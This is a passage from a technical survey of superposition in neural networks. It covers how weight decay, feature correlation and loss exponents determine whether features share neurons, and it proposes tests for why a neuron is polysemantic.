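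Without a penalty on the weights, the two arrangements have the same loss. Weight decay adds λ times the total squared weight to the loss, where λ is now the strength of the decay. Separate directions add 2λ and the shared direction adds λ, so the network gets a lower loss by sharing a direction and leaving the second dimension empty.

Two features that always occur together are arguably one feature, so suppose each also occurs alone with probability q. Separate directions still give no error. If the features share a direction, a feature that occurs alone produces two readouts of 1/2, when the correct values are 1 and 0. The squared errors add up to 1/2, and such inputs have probability 2q, so the expected error is q. Sharing therefore increases the error by q and reduces the weight decay penalty by λ, which gives a lower total loss when q is below λ.

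An antipodal pair does not reduce the weight penalty in this way, because two directions of length 1 have a total squared weight of 2 whether they are opposite or at right angles. The pairs that weight decay pushes together are therefore quite different from those in Lecomte and colleagues' model, where the two features on a neuron never occur together.

### Between sharing and separating

The best weights often lie between these two arrangements. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) gives the general solution for autoencoders without a ReLU. This solution depends on the principal directions of the data, which are uncorrelated combinations of the features, ordered by how much they vary. For the pair above, these are the sum and the difference of the two features, each divided by √2. The difference is nonzero only when one feature occurs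 alone, and its variance is q.

Kunin and colleagues proved that the best weights drop every principal direction whose variance is below a cut-off and shrink the rest. In the notation of the toy autoencoder, the cut-off is λ/2, and the output reproduces a fraction 1 − λ/(2v) of each remaining direction, where v is its variance. The ReLU doesn't change these solutions in the two-feature example, because none of the readouts are negative.

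The table gives the best linear solution for a pair of features that occur together so often that weight decay has almost no effect on the sum.

| Probability q of occurring alone | Angle between directions | Total squared weight | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ/2 or less | 0° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6λ | 44° | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| λ | 71° | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2λ | 82° | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| 10λ | 88.5° | 1.95 | 0.999 |

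At q = λ, the simple comparison gives a tie, with a loss of 2λ for both options. The best weights have a lower loss of 1.75λ, with an angle of 71 degrees between the two features. The features share a direction completely only when q is at most λ/2. Above that, the overlap shrinks quickly but never reaches zero.

The theorem also covers layers with as many dimensions as the input has coordinates. These layers drop weak directions too, so the effect doesn't depend on a shortage of dimensions. It also doesn't depend on tying the encoder to the decoder, because Kunin and colleagues showed that if the penalty applies to both, their weight matrices are transposes of each other at every critical point.

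Two merged features can still meet the recoverability condition in Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition. Suppose both are on together in 10% of inputs and each is on alone in 0.1%. The shared direction then gives an R² of about 0.994 for each feature, although the layer's activations can't be used to tell which feature is on when only one is. R² stays high because it is an average over the data, and inputs with only one of the features on are rare.

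Such a pair is slow to separate even without weight decay. From small starting weights, the sum grows at a rate of about 0.8 here (4 times its average squared size), while the difference grows at a rate of 4q, or 0.004. The network therefore learns what the features have in common about 200 times as fast as it learns to tell them apart. Weight decay lowers the growth rate of the difference to 4q − 2λ. When q is below λ/2, this rate is negative, and more training no longer helps separate the features.

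### When interference carries signal

Prieto and colleagues call the useful kind of overlap constructive interference. For a linear autoencoder without weight decay, the best WᵀW is the projection onto the m principal directions with the most variance. If ε_i is the error that remains in the output for feature i, the interference on that feature is

(1 − ‖w_i‖²) x_i − ε_i

When the data vary in no more than m directions, the error is zero and the interference is exactly proportional to the feature's own value, so it is zero when the feature is off. The feature's direction is too short to produce the full readout by itself, and the interference adds the rest. In the two-feature example, ‖w_i‖² is 1/2, so half of the readout comes from the feature's own direction and half from interference.

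Storing features this way requires smaller weights. If the network treats interference as noise and filters it out with a ReLU, each direction needs a length of about 1, so n features need a total squared weight of about n. A projection onto m dimensions has a total squared weight of exactly m. For 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, the total is 200 instead of about 10,000. Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay and a narrow layer together push even networks with a ReLU toward constructive interference.

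When the layer has a dimension for every feature, n equals m, so comparing them shows no saving. With spare dimensions, the saving depends on r, the number of directions the data vary in. A projection onto those directions alone needs a squared weight of only r, however wide the layer is. For the pair of features that always occur together, r = 1 and n = m = 2.

Real data rarely fit exactly into fewer directions, and the remaining error can produce false readouts of inactive features. A ReLU with a negative bias can suppress these false readouts, so the network can use helpful interference and filter out the rest.

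### Twelve months on a circle

Prieto and colleagues tested when networks do this by training autoencoders on 12 on/off features that stand for the months of the year. For each input they picked a month, placed it on a circle with a little noise, and switched each feature on with a probability that fell with its distance from that point. With the paper's default settings, the chosen month is on about 95% of the time, each of its two neighbors about 91%, and the opposite month about 0.1%. About four of the 12 features are on in a typical input, so the features are far from sparse.

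At widths below 6, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the months in a circle, as a linear autoencoder did. Neighboring months had similar directions, so each contributed to the other's readout.

From width 6 to width 10, the ReLU model switched to antipodal pairs. These need more weight than the linear solution (about 12 against 6 at width 6), but they can reproduce individual months more accurately. Pairing opposite months would seldom cause interference that a ReLU can't remove, because with the default settings they are on together in only about 0.5% of inputs, compared with 13% if the features were independent.

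At width 12, the directions became orthogonal and the circle disappeared. The data were as correlated as before, so correlation alone does not make a network superpose features when each can have its own dimension.

The way the data were generated helps explain the separation. Given a point on the circle, each month is on or off at random, independently of the others. I estimate from the default settings that about a third of each month's variance can't be predicted from the circle. Merging two months would lose that variance, just as merging the earlier pair loses the cases in which one feature occurs alone.

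The linear theory also predicts the effect of weight decay in this experiment. The data have a variance of at least about 0.08 in every direction, so a weak penalty such as λ = 0.01 would leave the weights close to the identity. With λ between roughly 0.3 and 1.8, only the two directions of the circle would remain, even in a layer with 12 dimensions. Prieto and colleagues varied the width rather than the decay, so nobody has yet checked this prediction for a network with a ReLU.

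### Correlated features that stay apart

Earlier experiments had suggested that networks tend to represent correlated features in orthogonal directions. Elhage and colleagues trained toy autoencoders on sets of linked features, such as an animal's fur, ears and eyes. All the features in a set were on or off together, but when on, each took its own random value between 0 and 1.

With two linked pairs in two dimensions, the models put the members of each pair at right angles, so only features from different pairs overlapped. In a larger model with two linked sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, although the layer stored twice as many features as it had dimensions.

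Three linked pairs in two dimensions left no room for this, and the models placed the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, pairs began to merge into a single direction that represented their sum. No pair had merged when features were on in less than about 5% of inputs, and all three had merged at 25%. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions.

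These results differ from the two-feature example because the features there had identical values whenever they occurred together. In Elhage and colleagues' data, a feature at 0.9 may occur with a partner at 0.2. The difference between the two values accounts for one-eighth of the pair's average squared size, so it is well worth using a spare dimension to represent it. Prieto and colleagues likewise note that every principal direction had substantial variance in the earlier experiments. Shi and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the feature distribution and the training objective, not on correlation alone.

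Correlation can also make it more predictable which features overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between class directions across ten models trained on each type of data. With uncorrelated inputs, the correlation of these angles between models was only about 0.17. It rose to between 0.25 and 0.47 when the classes were correlated only in pairs, and to between 0.80 and 0.92 when correlations linked all the classes.

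All of these models had three classes per dimension, so they could not give every class its own dimension. Still, the result matters for anyone trying to detect accidental overlap by training a network twice. Overlap caused by random starting weights should mostly change from run to run, but if the same two features overlap in both runs, the data may be the cause.

### Ten thousand words

Prieto and colleagues' largest experiment used real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions, and made each word an on/off feature. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The training set had about 1.6 million inputs.

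With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters of related words, such as sports terms or proper names. At 800 dimensions the clusters had weakened, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay. Across many widths, the clusters also persisted up to larger widths with decay than without it. One would expect this if the decay penalty outweighs the benefit of representing the small differences between words that usually occur together.

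Interference helps the model recover individual words. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the model's readout of it was near zero. In real passages, the model recovered the word with an R² above 0.5, because related words such as the band members' surnames contributed to the readout. This interference improved the readout in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When the related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU kept the false readout low.

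The months again formed a circle, this time in a layer with 1,000 dimensions. A linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98, even though no two months had orthogonal directions. The circle is better evidence of constructive interference than the decoder's score, because its order matches how often the months occur together in the text. The score alone is not strong evidence, since 12 overlapping directions can be easy to separate in 1,000 dimensions.

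Prieto and colleagues found the clusters even among words with an R² below 0.3, which the model could barely reconstruct. A word can sit near related words because the network has learned its general topic and little else. So when the clusters return under weight decay, that shows that related directions moved closer together, but not that the network could still recover each word.

Even the model with 800 dimensions had more than 12 words per dimension, so this experiment didn't test what happens when every word has its own dimension. As the layer got wider, some groups of features separated sooner than others. The months were nearly orthogonal at a width where the Roman numerals, which are less frequent, still overlapped in an ordered pattern. Extra dimensions went first to the features that mattered more for the loss.

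### When weight decay reduces superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that more weight decay gives less superposition, which seems to conflict with the previous result. They trained toy autoencoders with 10 to 100 hidden dimensions on 1,000 independent features, and counted a feature as represented if its weight vector was longer than 1/2.

With little weight decay, nearly all 1,000 features had a direction, but with strong decay only about m did. The pattern held whether the features were equally common or a few were much more common than the others.

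Liu and colleagues also used negative weight decay, which gave the strongest superposition. Their version pulls every direction toward length 1, lengthening short directions and shortening long ones, whereas simply reversing the sign of weight decay would lengthen them all. As a result, a rare feature that the network would otherwise drop keeps a direction of appreciable length.

Liu and colleagues counted how many independent features get a direction, so "more superposition" in their finding means more features than dimensions. Prieto and colleagues looked at how correlated features are arranged once they have directions, so there it means more overlap between related features. Weight decay can reduce one kind of superposition while increasing the other.

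The linear theory suggests a common cause, which is that weight decay removes the directions in which the data vary least. If features are independent, those directions belong to the rarest features. An on/off feature with a dimension to itself is not worth storing once its probability falls below about λ/2, and interference in a crowded layer makes storing it even less worthwhile. The data vary least along the differences between features when the features are strongly correlated, and removing a difference leaves both features represented along the same direction.

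Suppose λ is 0.01, which puts the cut-off at 0.5%. The network then drops a feature that occurs independently in 0.3% of inputs. If two features occur together in 10% of inputs and each occurs alone in 0.3%, the network represents both with the same direction. A single network could drop the first feature and merge the other two even if it had a free dimension for every feature.

The direction of the effect can be compared across the two papers, but their decay settings can't be compared directly with each other or with λ. Liu and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step, so a decay of 0.1 in their paper does not mean a penalty of 0.1 times the squared weight.

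Ordinary weight decay does not rule out strong superposition in large networks either. Liu and colleagues examined the output weights of four families of language models and found that every token had a vector of appreciable length, although the models had far more tokens than dimensions. They did not establish why, but they suggest the cross-entropy loss as one possible reason, because it can reward a network for giving even an unimportant token a vector that points away from the others.

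At the other extreme, when weight decay was close to its maximum and a few features were much more common than the rest, Liu and colleagues' models sometimes represented fewer features than they had dimensions. They left out the other features despite having room for more.

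## 2025 to 2026: networks that are short of neurons and still do not share them

A network with 50 neurons and 100 sparse features can finish training with a neuron for each of 50 features and nothing for the other 50. If features share because room is scarce, a network with too few neurons and very sparse features should instead have several features on each neuron. Whether features share neurons depends largely on how heavily the loss function penalizes large errors. Researchers found this out through a dispute about networks that compute new features, where neurons are scarce rather than dimensions.

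### Storing a feature and computing a new one

The toy autoencoder returns the values it receives, so its hidden layer only stores features. Layers in real networks also compute new ones, such as whether two words are both present. Computing that feature takes a nonlinearity, because it is not a weighted sum of the old features. Each neuron supplies only one nonlinearity. A layer that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons performs computation in superposition.

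Computing with features takes much more room than storing them. Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that for tasks such as computing the AND of many pairs of features, a network with m′ outputs needs at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons. They contrast this with storing m′ features, which can take as few as about log m′ dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, a million outputs need at least about 3,700 neurons, while a million stored features can take as few as about 14 dimensions.

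Elhage and colleagues had already trained small networks to compute in 2022. The features were sparse, with values between −1 and 1, and the network had to output the absolute value of each:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Each feature needs two neurons, as in Jermyn and colleagues' absolute-value task, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution, with a separate pair of neurons for each feature.

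The researchers then trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. Each feature was 80% as important as the one before. Every neuron was monosemantic when each feature was on in 100% or 30% of inputs. A few slightly polysemantic neurons appeared at 10%, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic.

Some pairs of features shared a neuron unevenly. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −1/2 for feature B, and output weights of 1/2 for A and 2 for B. If B is −1, the neuron's activation is 1/2, which gives a correct readout of 1 for B and a false readout of 1/4 for A. If A is 1, the activation is 2, which gives a correct readout of 1 for A but a false readout of 4 for B. Another neuron pushes B's output far below zero whenever A would cause this false readout, and the ReLU on the output sets it to zero.

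All of this fits the capacity account. The networks in the later dispute had no ReLU on the output, which turns out to matter.

### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

To test a method for splitting a network's weights into components, one for each computation, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues needed a network that performed more computations than it had neurons. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), they trained one to output x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each of 100 features. Each feature was nonzero in 1% of inputs, with a value between −1 and 1.

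The features entered a 1,000-dimensional space along fixed random directions. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, supplied the x_i part. The layer had to compute the 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

The obvious baseline gives each of 50 functions its own neuron and ignores the rest. When an ignored feature is active, it is positive half the time, and its squared value then averages 1/3, so the average squared error is 1/6. With half the features ignored, the baseline loss is 1/12 per active feature, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all the features nearly alike. In one example, a feature with value 1 produced an output of about 1.6 instead of the correct 2.

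Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation". It looked like computation in superposition, but they suspected that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. Their experiments did not settle the question.

### A gain that came from the target

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to the residual connection. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03. The residual connection therefore adds a little of the other features to each output, and the neurons have to correct for this as well as supply the ReLUs. The network is equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons trained on the target

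y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the mixing matrix M contains the corrections.

When Bhagat and colleagues then set M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. Replacing M with a random matrix brought the gain back. The loss fell as the typical size of the random entries grew to about 0.03, then rose as they grew further.

The researchers also tested whether mixing helped only by steering training toward a good solution for the ReLUs. They trained a network with mixing and then continued training on the clean target, and the loss went straight back to the baseline.

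The clean task leaves so little to gain because, when only one feature is on, no arrangement of 50 neurons can beat the baseline under squared error. For the 100 inputs in which a single feature is on with value 1, the correct outputs form the 100 × 100 identity matrix. The network's outputs are weighted sums of 50 activations, so they form a matrix of rank at most 50. Any such matrix differs from the identity by a total squared error of at least 50, which is exactly the baseline's error.

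Mixing changes the matrix the network has to match. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' input weights were mostly positive, so a positive feature turns its neurons on and a negative one turns them off. For positive features, the network has to match I + M, where I is the identity. The identity stretches all 100 directions equally, so it doesn't matter which 50 the network leaves out. I + M stretches some directions by about 1.5 and others by 0.3, so the network can lose less by keeping the 50 that are stretched most.

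When the mixing is as strong as in the original network, I estimate that the directions the network leaves out add about 0.05 to the loss, compared with 0.083 on the clean task. The mixing that the network misses for negative features adds about 0.016. The total, about 0.065, is not far above the trained network's loss. This second amount grows with the square of the mixing strength, which may be why too much mixing raises the loss.

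This fits the measured weights, since the directions that the neurons read and write lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace that the mixing stretches most. Bhagat and colleagues also built a network by hand from a factorization of M alone. It beat the baseline but had higher loss and less sparse weights than the trained network, so they don't claim to have fully explained the solution.

They also addressed the earlier doubt about sparsity. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, but testing across sparsities revealed two types of solution. When each feature was active in less than about 5% of training inputs, networks spread their neurons over all the features and did worse on dense inputs. Above about 20%, networks typically gave half the features a neuron each and approximated the others with a roughly constant offset.

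### Every exponent above 2

The rank limit leaves nothing to gain because the loss is squared error. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, which made M zero, and trained the network to minimize the average of the error raised to the power q, for values of q other than 2. They again used 100 features and 50 neurons, with each feature on in 2% of inputs.

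With q = 2, the network computed half of the ReLUs almost perfectly and did not compute the other half. With q = 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8, it computed all 100 about equally well. The standard deviation of the features' squared errors, divided by their mean, measures how unevenly the errors were spread. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the rest all have the same error. It was 0.999 for q = 2 and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the higher exponents, and it varied by at most 0.003 between random seeds.

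The smallest case shows why the threshold is q = 2. Suppose a network has one neuron for two functions, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and only one feature is on at a time, with value 1. If the neuron serves only feature 1, the error is 0 when feature 1 is on and 1 when feature 2 is on. If it responds equally to both, its best output is 1/2 for both functions each time. This gives four errors of 1/2 across the two cases, and raising each to the power q gives a total of 4 × (1/2)^q, which is less than 1 only when q is above 2.

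| Exponent q | Loss from serving one feature | Loss from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.016 |

Sharing replaces one large error with several small ones. The higher the exponent, the less the small errors cost by comparison.

The two options tie at q = 2, so this example does not explain why training under squared error ends with dedicated neurons instead of some mixture. The tie also requires a linear output. In the toy autoencoder, where squared error does lead features to share, a ReLU on the output can set false readouts to zero. The absolute-value network also has a ReLU on its output.

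### A code of five to seven neurons

Two features that were both represented by the same single neuron would be merged. This doesn't happen in the network trained with q = 4, because each feature has a different set of neurons, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword. Each codeword has 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. There are more than two million ways to choose 5 neurons out of 50, so 100 features can easily have different codewords with little overlap.

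The codewords are easy to see in the input weights, because a feature's weights are about 0.34 on the neurons in its codeword and about −0.02 on all the others. When the feature is on and positive, the neurons in its codeword fire, and the small negative weights keep the rest off.

To test whether the set of neurons identifies the feature, the researchers took the activations that one feature produced and moved them onto the codeword neurons of another. They did this for every pair of features whose codewords had the same length. The feature whose neurons received the activations always had the largest output.

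The output weights mostly just reverse the input weights. They closely match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the trained output weights with this pseudoinverse, the loss rose by only 15%.

Once the codewords are known, three numbers are enough to describe the network: one weight for neurons inside a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The table compares the fourth-power loss of this three-number network with that of other networks.

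| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random network | 56 |
| One neuron for each of 50 features | 28 |
| The same, with a constant offset for the other 50 | 26 |
| Random codewords, three numbers | 1.90 |
| Random codewords with reduced overlap, three numbers | 1.36 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords, three numbers | 1.12 |

Each designed codeword has five neurons, every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, and the codewords overlap as little as the researchers could manage. They do as well as the trained codewords, so there seems to be nothing special about the particular sets of neurons that training finds.

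The trained network also makes its outputs too small. When a single feature is on, the output is about 0.81 times the correct value. Smaller outputs reduce the false readouts of other features but add some error on the active one.

The rank limit gives a rough idea of how large this effect should be. If the output is g times the correct value for every feature, the squares of the false readouts add up to at least g² per feature on average. Spread evenly over 99 outputs, each false readout is about g/10. The squared error is then

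(1 − g)² + g²

which is lowest at g = 1/2, with a value of 1/2, the same as the baseline's average. The fourth-power error is about

(1 − g)⁴ + 0.01g⁴

which is lowest at g = 0.82, with a value of about 0.006. The agreement with 0.81 may be partly luck, because real false readouts are uneven and several features are often on at once. This is probably also why the trained network beats the baseline by a factor of 28, and not by the factor of about 90 that this estimate gives.

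### What the code leaves unexplained

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim can explain only part of the 13% gap in loss between the three-number description and the trained network. Letting each input weight take its own value brings the loss to within 5% of the trained network's. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, as one would expect if the network compensates for heavily used neurons, and this accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the weights within codewords. But the best weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron has the same number of features, and the researchers don't know why.

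They also trained a network ten times larger, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, and its errors were again spread evenly. They did not check whether it used the same kind of code.

Separate experiments support the effect of the exponent. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small networks and compared the average squared false readout with the minimum the rank limit allows. The average was within 0.02% of that minimum with fourth-power error, but 19 to 32 times the minimum with squared error. This ratio grows when some features have a much smaller share of the available dimensions than others, as happens when a network ignores half of the features.

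Borobia and colleagues found that random codes come within 0.05% of the limit, so being close to it does not show that a trained code is especially good. A stricter test measures how many features can be active before, in the worst case, a linear rule cannot recover some feature. With squared error, recovery could fail with just one active feature. With fourth-power error, recovery remained possible with up to 4 active features in the narrowest networks and 10 in the widest. Random codes did worse on this test, but the advantage of the trained codes shrank from 42% to 18% as the networks got wider.

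### Sharing without a higher exponent

Like a higher exponent, putting more weight on errors in the active feature can favor sharing. Suppose the loss is squared error, but errors on the active feature count w times as much as false readouts of the others. For the 50 neurons and 100 features above, the best evenly shared code then has a loss of w/(w + 1), and the baseline has a loss of w/2. The two losses are equal when w = 1, and the shared code has the lower loss for any larger w.

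Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, used a weighting of this kind. The network received 100 on/off features, usually with three on at a time, and had to output the AND of every pair. Almost all of the 4,950 answers are 0 on any given input, so Newgas weighted the loss to count three groups of pairs equally: those with neither feature on, those with one on and those with both on.

Every neuron in the trained network contributed to every output, even when the network had enough neurons to give each pair its own. One neuron per pair would have been enough, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes an AND exactly. Newgas also used weight decay, which favors spreading a computation over many small weights. Unlike the squared-error network with 50 neurons, this network shared neurons that it could have kept separate.

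In a typical solution, each neuron's input weights take one of two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25, in no apparent order. For any two features, the neurons fall into four groups. The table gives each group's activation when the bias is 0.05 and no other features are on.

| Features on | Weights 0.1 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Weights −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
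| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only the first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the inner two and multiplying by 4 gives 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. Other active features add noise, but averaging over the many neurons in each group reduces it.

### Readable features that nobody trained

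This recipe doesn't need carefully chosen input weights. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the output weights, the pattern of readouts was similar. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) had already proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a wide enough layer with random weights almost always makes the AND of every pair readable. For a fixed error and a fixed limit on how many features are on, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

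The proof also sorts the neurons by the signs of their weights. The readout for the AND of two features adds the activations of neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign, and subtracts those of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. Suppose the weights come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If only one feature is on, the average activation is about 0.40 in both groups, so the difference is zero. If both are on, the averages are about 0.80 and 0.33. Multiplying the difference of 0.47 by about 2.1 gives the correct answer of 1.

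Nobody trained this layer to compute any ANDs, and later layers may never use them. Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain a puzzling result from Sam Marks, who found that one can read off the XOR of arbitrary pairs of concepts (whether exactly one of the two is present) in language models. They warn that even a direction that explains 80% of the variance in a concept may be weak evidence that the model uses it. Their theorem concerns on/off features and very large layers, so we can't use it to work out how many readable features in a particular small network are unused.

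Shi and colleagues therefore rank a successful readout near the bottom of their scale of evidence about a feature. Stronger claims require changing the feature inside the network and measuring the effect on the output, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did when they moved activations from one codeword to another.

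## What neuron counts get wrong in the search for circuits

Interventions like these take work, so a researcher looking for a circuit in a small network may begin by comparing the number of neurons with the number of features. Even if neurons are plentiful, this comparison alone can't show that each one has a single role, and a neuron with two roles doesn't prove that the network was short of room. A wider layer may not remove such neurons, although it does help when scarcity is the cause. One trained copy may also not be enough to show how the network does its task.

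### Neurons in a known circuit

Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse language models show unusually clearly what neurons do in a circuit. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task while every other node was fixed at its average activation. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Attention heads move information between words, and the residual stream is the running list of numbers that all layers share.

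The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Freezing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer writes to two channels. The first is positive for both kinds of mark, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

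If x₁ stands for a double mark and x₂ for a single mark, the channels carry roughly x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. When the weights are equal in size, this is a 45-degree rotation of an orthogonal pair, so both channels respond to both marks, but the directions for the two marks remain orthogonal. The rotation is useful because the attention head needs separate signals for whether a token is a quotation mark and which kind it is. If the features are instead taken to be "quotation mark" and "type of mark", each channel has a single role, so whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on the list of features one starts with.

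Circuits for harder tasks were less tidy, and their concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful to the model, or that the model's layers, though thousands of units wide, are still too narrow.

Researchers can also easily assign a neuron a single role by mistake. They often collect the inputs that activate it most and describe what those inputs have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this method in 2021 on sentence embeddings from the language model BERT. Shi and colleagues report that annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences for single coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text.

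### Two mixed neurons with different causes

Suppose that two toy autoencoders each have two neurons for two equally common features, with no biases. In both networks, neuron 1 responds positively to feature 1 and negatively to feature 2. The first network stores a rotated orthogonal pair:

w₁ = (0.71, 0.71), w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71)

The second stores an antipodal pair and leaves neuron 2 empty:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1, 0)

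Neuron 1 looks much the same in both, but the table of inner products WᵀW does not:

| | Rotated pair | Antipodal pair |
|---|---|---|
| First row of WᵀW | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Second row of WᵀW | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Capacity of each feature | 1/(1 + 0) = 1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Total capacity | 2 | 1 |

Each layer has two dimensions for its two features, so a shortage of neurons explains neither network.

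The next table shows the two readouts before and after removing neuron 1 by setting its activation to zero. Zero is also the neuron's average activation here, so freezing it at the average would give the same result.

| Features on | Rotated, intact | Rotated, neuron 1 removed | Antipodal, intact | Antipodal, neuron 1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
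| Only feature 2 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without neuron 1, the rotated network can still detect that a feature is on, but not which one. The antipodal network loses both features. If a researcher recorded only that the loss rose for each feature, neuron 1 would look like a shared part of two circuits in both networks.

The effect of removing a neuron also depends on the pair's angle to the axes. If the antipodal pair lies along a diagonal, with w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, −0.71), removing neuron 1 only halves the correct readouts. Before the removal, WᵀW, including the overlap between the two features, is the same as for a pair lying along an axis.

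Switching on both features at once is a better test, because the intact rotated network returns both and the intact antipodal network returns neither. These inputs have to be constructed deliberately, because an ordinary test set seldom contains two rare features together.

A linear probe, a linear rule fitted to predict a feature from the activations, also distinguishes the two cases. It recovers both features exactly from the rotated pair. For the antipodal pair, Shi and colleagues show that its R² can't exceed 1/2, however rare the features are, while a decoder with a ReLU reaches about 0.99 at p = 0.01. A probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the layer does represent, because the feature shares its dimension with another. In the Wikipedia model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder met a threshold of 0.5 for the 522 most frequent words. Another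 4,073 words met it only with a nonlinear decoder.

Capacity alone is not a complete diagnosis either. Two merged features with w₁ = w₂ = (0.71, 0) have a capacity of 1/2 each, the same as the antipodal pair. The two cases differ in the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW, which are positive for the merged features and negative for the antipodal pair.

### Tests that separate the causes

Four simple tests can help show why a neuron responds to two features. One can retrain the network with a wider layer, retrain it from a different random seed, change the data so that the two features occur together more often while each keeps the same overall frequency, or inspect WᵀW. The table gives the expected results for each cause.

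| Cause | Widen the layer | Change the seed | Raise co-activation | Inspect WᵀW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Overlap disappears once each feature can have a dimension (measured) | Overlaps mostly change if inputs are uncorrelated (measured) | The two features separate if they can share with others instead (measured) | Overlaps, with little capacity unused (measured) |
| Chance | Sharing becomes rarer but doesn't stop (measured) | Different pairs share (inferred) | The pair separates slowly, or stays put under an L1 penalty (inferred) | A few strongly negative entries, with capacity unused (measured) |
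| Correlation with weight decay | Overlap remains (inferred) | The same features overlap (inferred) | Overlap increases (inferred) | Positive entries (measured only in crowded layers) |
| Mere rotation | Neurons stay mixed (inferred) | The mixture changes (inferred) | No effect (inferred) | No overlaps (inferred) |

All the measurements come from toy models. The co-activation result for scarcity comes from Elhage and colleagues' experiments with linked feature pairs. The width result for chance comes from Lecomte and colleagues, whose n²/(4m) count shrinks as the layer widens but never reaches zero.

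The predictions for correlation rest mainly on the theory of linear autoencoders. The closest measurement for the seed test is a comparison of class directions across ten models, but it comes from layers without spare dimensions.

If the layer has no privileged basis, the loss is the same for every rotation, so the predictions for rotation do not need an experiment.

When the features are known, it is best to check WᵀW first, because it immediately rules out a mere rotation. Making two features co-occur more often can then help show whether they were paired by chance or because they are correlated, since it should push an antipodal pair apart and pull a correlated pair together. This test can fail if co-activation is raised too far, because weight decay can merge even a chance pair once its features rarely occur alone.

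The effect of widening a network is hard to isolate because retraining at a new width also changes the random starting weights. If two features stop sharing a neuron in a single wider run, the cause may be the extra neurons or the new starting weights. Distinguishing the two would require training with several seeds at each width.

### More neurons, more possible circuits

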